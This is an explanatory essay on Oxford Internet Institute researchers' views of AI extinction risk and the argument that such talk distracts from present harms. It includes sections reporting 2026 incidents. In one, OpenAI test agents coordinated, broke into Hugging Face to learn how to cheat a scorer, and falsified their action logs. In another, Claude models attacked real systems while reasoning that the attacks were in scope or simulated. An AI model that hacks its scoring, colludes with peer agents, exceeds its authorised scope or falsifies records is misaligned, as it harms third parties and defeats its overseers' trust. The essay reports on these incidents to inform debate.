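Müller and Cannon (2021) offer Floridi better support in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They find two premises in the standard argument for existential risk. The "singularity claim" is that AI may reach superintelligence, at which point people lose control of it. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of making more paper clips. Müller and Cannon argue that the singularity claim needs general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If they're right, the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

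Suppose a machine whose goal is to win at chess works out that it could win by sabotaging its opponent's computer. To do this, it must be able to reason about the world beyond the board. It would be odd if it could consider anything in that world except whether winning a game justifies committing a crime. It might therefore reconsider its goal, whereas a machine that could reason only about the board would not be much of a threat.

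Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the standard argument was "very much alive and kicking". The chess example is weak because it assumes that a machine able to question a goal would give it up. A tobacco executive can understand every argument against selling cigarettes and still sell them. A machine might also register a moral objection and carry on, if its training gave the objection too little weight.

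The numbered argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence", so it avoids the change of meaning. But its supporters then have to show that skill at finding ways to reach a goal is enough for a machine to escape human control. Müller and Cannon doubt that it is, but they accept that instrumental AI could do "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly. They agree with those who warn of extinction that a machine can cause a disaster without general intelligence, but disagree with them about how large the disaster could be.

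### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. Some of the agents went beyond their task and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an internal prototype, which the company never intended to release, was mainly responsible.

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack.

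Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. The investigators inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they tended to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. The version of the report on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

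Some agents also falsified small parts of the record of their actions, usually to deceive the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

METR describes what the agents believed and wanted. Floridi would object to both verbs, but the incident is just as worrying without them. Hundreds of programs took a long series of effective actions that their developer didn't want, and they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. This supports the objection to Floridi. It also counts against the hope that a machine able to look beyond its task will decide against it, since the agents wrote the moral objection themselves and most carried on. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

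Floridi can point out that people set the impossible tasks and failed to isolate the agents. He could also call the agents stupid. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers their tasks required, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. METR believes OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face or anyone else. Their mistake is a good example of the brittleness Floridi described, but here it made them more dangerous.

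### Claude's real targets

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model was instructed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a human configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was within the exercise's scope because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, though it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the scenario. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated.

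In July Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, but it changed its assessment after re-running parts of them with altered evidence. When there were clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let them continue, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no goals beyond those tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

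The Opus 4.7 case fits Floridi's account well. People told a program to attack something, accidentally connected it to the internet and didn't say which systems were off limits. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The Mythos 5 case fits the objection better, because clearer information about the targets did little to stop the model.

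Better design seems to help. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Floridi's early remedy was to move a dangerous agent to a disconnected part of the network. That is less reassuring, because the testers thought Claude was already in one.

Neither company's incidents show by themselves that AI could cause extinction. The agents were trying to pass tests, and the investigators didn't report any plan to take power or harm people. All of the damage was to computer systems, which are about as enveloped as any environment can be. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI reported that the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A system that threatened humanity would need to act far more widely and overcome much more determined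 resistance.

The investigations can't rule out such a system either. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence better supports the narrower reading in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that the incident shows how aggressively advanced agents may pursue the goals people give them.

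## What have Oxford Internet Institute researchers said about extinction risk and longtermism?

OII researchers made most of their public comments about human extinction in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wachter and Mittelstadt were the bluntest. They called the catastrophe imagined and thought that talking about it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Some colleagues were milder, and others commented on AI safety policy without saying whether they found extinction plausible. By 2026 Wachter and Mittelstadt were writing less about whether the warnings were true and more about what AI companies owe the public.

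### The warnings of 2023

Other Oxford researchers were among the first to warn British politicians. Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering, gave evidence to MPs on 25 January 2023, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Cohen said superhuman AI "could kill everyone" and wanted governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. Osborne called the bleak scenario realistic, according to Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament*.

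Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* gives more of their reasoning. Osborne feared that AI systems would pursue "the goals we say, not the goals we want". For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might remove patients who still need treatment. Osborne also warned of an arms race between countries. Neither witness would give a firm date for dangerous AI, and Cohen explained why with the story of Rutherford and the nuclear chain reaction.

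In March more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter warning of a "profound risk" to humanity. They asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google and began to speak publicly about the technology's dangers.

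The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a much shorter statement on 30 May. Its 22 words called for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that day that more than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The organisers kept the statement short because the signers didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was also meant to show experts who worried about the most severe risks that many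 others did too.

This worked well for collecting signatures, but it left critics little to examine. Someone could sign whether they thought the chance of extinction was 30% or one in a thousand. The signers also gave no mechanism or date.

### Wachter and Mittelstadt's answer

On 15 May, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) replied to Hinton and the March letter in *No need to wait for the future*. They wrote that humanity was "not currently on a path" to machines that could surpass and replace human intelligence, and doubted whether such machines were possible at all. They also argued that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention from real ethical dangers".

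They spent most of the comment on those dangers. A recruitment program might favour men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men. The programmers' website Stack Overflow had banned answers written by ChatGPT, which looked human but were often wrong. A medium-sized data centre used an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and computing produced more emissions than aviation. The water and emissions comparisons cover all computing, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from AI. Wachter and Mittelstadt admitted that nobody could be sure, because companies hadn't published the data.

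They gave no argument for their forecast, and the mathematical proofs and automated AI research of 2026 make their "not on a path" claim much harder to defend than it was in May 2023.

Bloomberg published Wachter's response to the Center for AI Safety's statement on 31 May, and PYMNTS's *Oxford Professor Says AI Threat Is Bias, Discrimination, Environmental Impact* repeats the main points. She called extinction a "science fiction fantasy", whereas bias, discrimination and environmental damage were happening "right here, right now" and people could measure them. She wanted more attention to workers whom AI might replace, and said that the "Terminator scenario" had "completely sidelined" such problems. (PYMNTS gives the water figure as 360 gallons a day, a misprint for 360,000.)

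According to PYMNTS, Wachter also said that the Terminator scenario might or might not happen in a couple of hundred years. She concedes more than Floridi, who expects that true AI will never arrive. Her statement also doesn't quite fit the word "fantasy", because something that might happen in 200 years is a distant risk.

Wachter's point about measurement is a better reason to start with measurable harms than to doubt extinction risk. A regulator can count how many women a hiring program rejects today, but there is no such count for extinction. Still, being hard to measure doesn't make a danger smaller, as her own example of water use shows.

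That October, Wachter (2023) gave a public lecture at Gresham College in London, *How AI Disrupts the Law*, on misinformation, discrimination and workplace automation.

### Four reactions to Bletchley

The British government invited about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and campaign groups to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. A week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said the UK wouldn't "rush to regulate" a technology it didn't yet understand.

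Mittelstadt disagreed in Oxford University's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He pointed out that researchers had spent years mapping AI's risks and working out how to reduce them, and that legislators had written general rules, such as the EU's 1995 data protection directive, before they knew what technology would bring. He was relieved that the government's reports paid more attention to near-term risks than he had expected, because he had feared a summit about "far-fetched long-term risks".

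Mittelstadt's relief didn't last. After the summit, Oxford University collected its experts' reactions in *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, and his was the most critical from the OII. Twenty-eight countries had signed a declaration, the UK had launched an AI Safety Institute, and everyone had agreed that more research was necessary. To him this felt like "a step in the wrong direction". He thought the organisers had defined safety narrowly, around existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so had ignored a decade of work on the harms of existing systems. He didn't want governments to use frontier AI as "an excuse" for leaving those harms unregulated.

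He was right that Britain passed no new AI law at the summit, but he described the summit's subject too narrowly. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and also disliked the existential-risk framing, noted that the summit's declaration extended "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals.

Ana Valdivia also wanted Britain to regulate. Mittelstadt saw attention to frontier AI as a reason governments were neglecting regulation, but Valdivia used the discussions of future dangers to argue for it. She noted that delegates had discussed misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and concluded that Sunak was wrong to call legislation premature. She wrote that it was "potentially too late".

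Keegan McBride, a lecturer in AI, government and policy, assessed the summit as diplomacy. He thought Britain had failed in its attempt to lead the world in AI safety because a G7 agreement and an American executive order had undercut its efforts. He expected little from the declaration. He didn't say whether extinction was plausible or whether talking about it did any harm.

Helen Margetts, a political scientist at the OII, attended the AI Safety Summit. Its "narrow focus" on existential risks had lowered her expectations, and she disliked hearing speakers repeat that "science fiction has become science fact". But in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, Margetts (2023) saw "definite progress" in the agreement to cooperate on testing models. She also wanted research into how likely an existential catastrophe is and what effects it would have, whatever people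 currently believe about it.

This was the most useful of the four responses. Research of that kind could show whether Mittelstadt's description, "far-fetched," was right. It need not replace action on present harms, since a government can pay for a study of loss of control and pass a law on hiring programs in the same year.

The disagreement didn't follow departmental lines either. Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school, who had co-written capAI, said before the summit that existential fears were "misplaced" because AI was several stages of development away from being that powerful. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer, was one of 25 scientists who complained in May 2024 that world leaders were doing too little about AI's risks, according to Oxford University's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Osborne and Barez called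 for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, much as Margetts had called for research.

### From Paris to the public as shareholder

By the Paris summit of February 2025, American and European leaders were complaining about red tape, and Wachter was defending regulation. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, she said that she often asks people to list the laws that are holding AI back. She said that in many areas there aren't any, and that elsewhere the laws are too weak to slow anyone down. She also asked why a company whose products are as good as it claims wouldn't guarantee their safety by accepting liability for them.

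Wachter called the concentration of power "probably the most important thing", because a few firms supply the chips and computing services that everyone else depends on. She also rejected the idea of an AI arms race, in which each country lowers its standards to stay ahead of the others. Osborne had also warned MPs about a race between countries, though he was thinking of military technology and Wachter of safety standards and public values. Both would want governments to stop competing in this way.

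Wachter and Mittelstadt developed the point about power in a June 2026 paper with Daria Onitiu and Netta Weinstein about public support for AI companies. As summarised in *Rethinking EU AI policy* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), governments give the industry tax breaks, money, and privileged access to land, water, electricity and data. The researchers also count weaker laws as a subsidy, because the public bears the cost when a company no longer has to protect people's privacy or the environment. They therefore describe the public as a shareholder "in all but name" that receives very little in return.

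The researchers want governments to require any company applying for a subsidy to predict measurable benefits for people's relationships, competence and autonomy, and to hold it accountable for the results. They chose these three because psychologists widely accept them as sources of happiness. For example, if a company wanted cheap land for a data centre and promised that its chatbot would help lonely people, it would later have to show that users had more contact with other people, and not just longer conversations with the chatbot.

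The proposal would be hard to enforce. One data centre may serve millions of users in dozens of countries, and researchers would struggle to separate its effect on their happiness from everything else in their lives. But governments already grant subsidies in return for promised jobs and growth, which are also hard to attribute. Asking for evidence of some benefit is better than assuming it. The journal *Royal Society Open Science* accepted the full paper, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), in August.

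Wachter made the same case to a wider audience on 8 July in a Computer Weekly article, *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*. She wrote that AI systems pose "severe and uncertain risks for society". Her examples were discrimination, damage to health from weaker environmental laws, and shortages of water and electricity around data centres. She didn't mention extinction or call anybody's fears science fiction.

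On 20 October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) turned to the extinction warnings themselves in *AI's existential crisis*. They argue that people shouldn't settle for promises of growth from companies that call their own products a threat to humanity, because the public pays for those products and keeps them running.

They have therefore shifted their emphasis from arguing that extinction is implausible to demanding that the companies be held to account. There is no sign that they have changed their minds about extinction, since someone could make the October demand whether they believed the companies' warnings or thought them absurd. The demand isn't entirely new, as Mittelstadt had said in October 2023 that the business models behind frontier AI shouldn't get "a free pass". The newer argument is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. If a company says its product might kill everyone,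 the public has good reason to ask what it is getting for its money, whether the company is right or exaggerating.

### Who benefits from the warnings?

Wachter and Mittelstadt dispute the forecast, saying that machines aren't about to surpass people. They also argue on moral grounds that the people AI is harming now should come first. Critics of extinction warnings often also question the interests of the people who issue them, though the OII's researchers have done so less directly than others.

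Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher outside the OII, said before the Bletchley summit that technology executives' conflicts of interest "run too deep" for them to advise governments on regulation. She said serious researchers, many of them women, had warned about AI for years, but politicians took an interest only when powerful men with ties to big companies did. Felipe Thomaz, of Oxford's business school, said the summit and the American executive order resulted from a successful lobbying campaign. In his view, the largest companies wanted rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow.

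Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American tobacco executives who met in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against cigarettes. The executives decided to call for more research, which delayed regulation. He argues that AI companies achieve something similar by filling the debate with possible future risks. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

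The tobacco comparison fits Mittelstadt's complaint about Bletchley, where governments agreed on more research and put off legislation. But it is a weak reason to disbelieve the warnings. Tobacco companies wrongly denied that their product was dangerous, and if they had instead exaggerated the danger to keep out competitors, cigarettes would still have caused cancer.

Some of those who gave warnings also had less to gain than an AI company's chief executive. Hinton had left Google, and Cohen was a student. Osborne had co-founded an AI company, Mind Foundry, but in Computer Weekly's *AI interview* she said the private sector had been "a bit too powerful" in AI and wanted tighter limits on it. She shares much of Wachter's view of the companies but rejects her view of the risk. The OII's ethicists also have conflicts of interest, because technology companies have paid for some of their research.

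A speaker's interests are a good reason to check what they say and to keep them from writing the rules. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) treats these issues separately, arguing that governments should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating rivalry with China.

### Two ways to count the lives at stake

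One longtermist argument for reducing extinction risk rests on a calculation that Bostrom made well known. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for 100 years. Then 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ people have yet to live. Even a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by only one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

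There is also a case for taking extinction risk seriously that counts only people alive today. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, that is 82 million expected deaths, more than the population of the United Kingdom. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long thought that AI's abilities are overrated, signed the March 2023 letter and said in an interview in The Ruffian that even a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe deserves attention.

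The two ways of counting give very different results for the same policy:

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Expected lives saved among 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 82 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | 100 million |

A policy that removes a full percentage point of risk is worth a great deal by either method. Longtermism makes the most practical difference in the bottom row. There, a health programme certain to save 1,000 people does far more good than the policy if we count only the living, but far less if we also count everyone who might be born.

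The larger numbers depend heavily on the assumption that humanity will last for a billion years if it survives this danger. If it faces a 1% risk of extinction in every later century, it will last for about 100 more centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹¹ future people, and the policy in the bottom row saves 1,000 of them in expectation instead of 100 million. In Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad, who also doubts that an intelligence explosion is likely, discusses how assumptions about population can mislead people about existential risk.

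If Wachter and Mittelstadt's forecast is correct, it is a good answer to the argument about people alive today. If the chance of extinction in our lifetimes is one in a million, the expected deaths fall from 82 million to 8,200. If the danger is 200 years away, as Wachter suggested it might be, it won't kill anyone alive today. But a low probability isn't enough to answer the longtermist calculation, because a risk of one in a million can still be cut by one in 100 million. A better reply is that nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by such a tiny amount or raises it.

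Someone who makes the moral objection, that we owe more to existing people than to possible ones, can reject the longtermist calculation without disputing any of its probabilities. But such a critic must still account for the 82 million expected deaths, which would be among the existing people Wachter and Mittelstadt want to protect. The critic could reply that preventing a certain harm is better than gambling on preventing an uncertain one. This is reasonable when the difference in expected harm is small, but with so many lives at stake, the critic would also need to show that the risk is much lower than 1%, or that nothing governments do would reduce it.

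The complaint about interests doesn't refute either calculation. It matters only if someone's sole reason for believing the 1% figure is that a company's chief executive gave it.

### Do they reject longtermism?

These researchers criticize conclusions that longtermists draw about AI, but the word "longtermism" doesn't appear in Wachter and Mittelstadt's comment of May 2023, Mittelstadt's remarks about Bletchley, or Wachter's article of July 2026. Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people and the planet, but they didn't argue that future people matter less than present ones. Their concern about emissions suggests they think otherwise, since today's emissions will affect people not yet born.

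Other critics do name longtermism. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) accuses "AI doomsayers" of supporting their claims with effective altruism and longtermism, and links longtermism's appeal to the "sheer number" of future people. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, want policymakers to stop concentrating on "Longtermist Abstractions", though they say they take long-term risks seriously.

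Wachter and Mittelstadt may have been wise not to address longtermism, since the warnings of 2023 didn't depend on it. The 22-word statement didn't mention future generations, and when Cohen told MPs that AI could kill everyone, he was talking about people alive today.

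## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, Wachter and Mittelstadt complained that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from real dangers. That is a claim about cause and effect, which researchers can test, but the distraction argument combines several such claims. Talk of extinction might make ordinary people worry less about biased hiring programs, or it might divert journalists, grants, laws or civil servants from the problem. Any of these effects could happen without the others.

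| What might shift | Evidence for distraction | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | They worry as much as before, or more |
| Media coverage | Extinction stories replace stories about present harms | They add to the total coverage of AI |
| Research money | Funders move grants from bias to extinction | Both kinds of grant grow |
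| Legislation | Legislators shelve a bill on present harms to work on catastrophes | They pass both, or shelve the bill for another reason |
| Public bodies | An agency moves staff or duties from present harms to extreme risks | It hires extra staff, or cuts both kinds of work |

Each row also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a research funder spends £5 million on bias one year and £6 million the next. If it would have spent £8 million without the extinction warnings, they distracted from bias even though the budget grew. Nobody can observe what the funder would have spent, so confident claims on either side usually go beyond the evidence. Public concern is easier to study because an experimenter can show the warnings to some people and not to others.

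### What frightening headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

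The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

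Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted for this. Only three results in the table pass the adjusted test: both figures in the top row, and the rise of 0.18 in February. The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and any effect they had on concern about immediate harm in February was an increase.

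The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that favours the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the adjusted threshold, so ignoring it would be wrong. But the larger June experiment found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction.

People also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, but thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened. Someone who took human extinction literally would be unlikely to give it the same impact rating as biased software, so the ratings may only roughly reflect what people think.

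*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Participants in the experiments could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an editor can't lead the front page with both, and a minister may get only one bill into the parliamentary timetable. The experiments also measured people's answers after a single sitting. By 2024 even the control group had probably seen a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments tested the effect of five more headlines. Wachter's complaint was mainly about which problems get dealt with, and that depends on companies, funders and governments as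 well as on readers.

Still, the results make it less plausible that talk of extinction distracts politicians by changing public opinion. If voters kept worrying about bias and job losses, politicians who neglected those problems weren't following public opinion. Advocacy groups also report that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained public campaigning, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). On that evidence, a campaigner who wants to prevent extinction might do better to start with present harms.

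### Searches, grants and laws

There is much less evidence about money and media attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on an analysis by Grunewald, who compared the months before and after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was writing for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI catastrophe. He disclosed that he was closer to people with that worry than to those focused on present harms.

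He found no sign that attention to present harms had collapsed. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, and several well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year.

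A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the extinction warnings distracted people, because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and made people more interested in almost everything about AI. Suppose searches for algorithmic bias rose from 100 a day to 150. Without the warnings, they might have reached 180, in which case the warnings distracted people, or only 130, in which case the warnings helped.

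Grunewald tried to address this by estimating the effect of interest in extinction separately from that of interest in AI generally. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. More interest in extinction was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright, slightly fewer for AI ethics, and more for the Algorithmic Justice League. He acknowledged that his model left out other causes and called the evidence weak. Grants also take time, so a funder that awarded money in August may have largely made its decision before the warnings. His data, which stop in late 2023, are evidence against immediate, severe damage to present-harms research, but not against a gradual decline.

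Policymakers continued to address present harms after the extinction warnings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first big American policy after the warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee didn't rule out a catastrophe, but it also addressed disinformation and child abuse material.

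Laws against AI's present harms have suffered setbacks since then. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring and credit-scoring programs, but none of its stated reasons concerned extinction.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues wrote out a version with explicit premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. For each, they asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether the effect would take attention from present harms.

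| Supposed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Extra money could also support work on present harms. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They were already powerful, and executives in other industries have usually played risks down. Academics and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement. |
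| AI companies steer public debate towards the future | There is little evidence of this. Google's chief executive called biased results from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Biden's order and the bills Newsom signed dealt with present problems. |

The second premise is that if these effects exist, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt this premise too. That premise holds only if attention to one danger must reduce attention to the other. They think a large risk may instead prompt people to look at many ways AI could go wrong. They call the argument "largely unsupported", although they accept that some distraction could occur in practice.

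They argue well against the claim that extinction talk caused the AI boom. Their case on politics is weaker, because the California legislature still had to spend time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Their evidence that attention to present harms has grown comes largely from Grunewald, so the two works don't independently confirm each other. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Uuk's job, like Floridi's funding from Google, is a reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

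More importantly, the list of effects leaves out government departments moving staff from one problem to another, which is where critics have their best evidence.

Showing that extinction warnings distract from present harms would not settle how large the risk of extinction is. A fire alarm interrupts a lecture, but the interruption is justified if the building is on fire. Grunewald concluded that the two camps would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

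### Staff and agendas in 2023

The UK government's introduction to the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety as preventing many kinds of harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm. But it deliberately limits the summit to misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. Officials wrote that they didn't mean to play down misinformation, bias or automation, but that existing international bodies and national policies could deal with those better.

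The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* devotes the first three of four roundtables on risks to misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered other effects frontier AI might have on society, including on crime, elections and global inequality. Its participants objected to this ranking, and the *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023) records their view that known risks were already "an existential threat to democracy".

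A summit can reasonably concentrate on problems that need international agreement if somebody else deals with the rest. A climate summit, for example, can concentrate on emissions and leave litter to local councils. In Britain, the bodies dealing with AI's other problems included the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that Floridi had advised.

The unit's advisory board met for the last time on 5 September 2023. According to the minutes published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), staff said other parts of government were calling on their expertise because of the new emphasis on AI safety. Board members worried whether the algorithmic transparency team would have enough people during the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge". That team ran a standard under which public bodies disclose how they use algorithms to make decisions about people. The board also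 told a visiting minister it was concerned about support for the unit's work amid competing priorities.

Two days later, the government renamed its £100 million AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. The advisory board closed on 9 September. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quotes a member who had expected the board to continue. The member contrasted the taskforce's interest in longer-term security with the unit's work on "actual tools that are being used".

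This is the most direct evidence of distraction, because people inside government described the competition for staff while it was happening. But the minutes record a worry, and they don't show how many people moved or what work stopped. The tasks that staff listed under "AI safety" included a £1 million annual prize, a response to a review of computing power, and plans for AI skills. These have more to do with economic ambition than with extinction. A grant competition on bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was still due to open in October.

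The unit's problems also began before the warnings. A former senior official told The Record that ministers had lost interest as governments changed, and that the unit never got the legal independence its founders expected. The government said that the board's members had fixed terms and that it now wanted advice from a wider group. The surge probably weakened a unit that was already weak.

### Why did Britain's AI Safety Institute drop bias?

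Fear of extinction brought money and staff to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which also planned to study discrimination. Britain founded the institute at the height of the extinction debate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) names four early priorities for testing: dangerous skills that criminals could use, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The effects on society include biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. In 2024 the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on these effects.

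On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

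Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed discrimination among those priorities. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that his department dealt with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But paying outsiders to develop fairer software is no substitute for a public body that has access to the leading models and could test them for discrimination itself. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" by the change.

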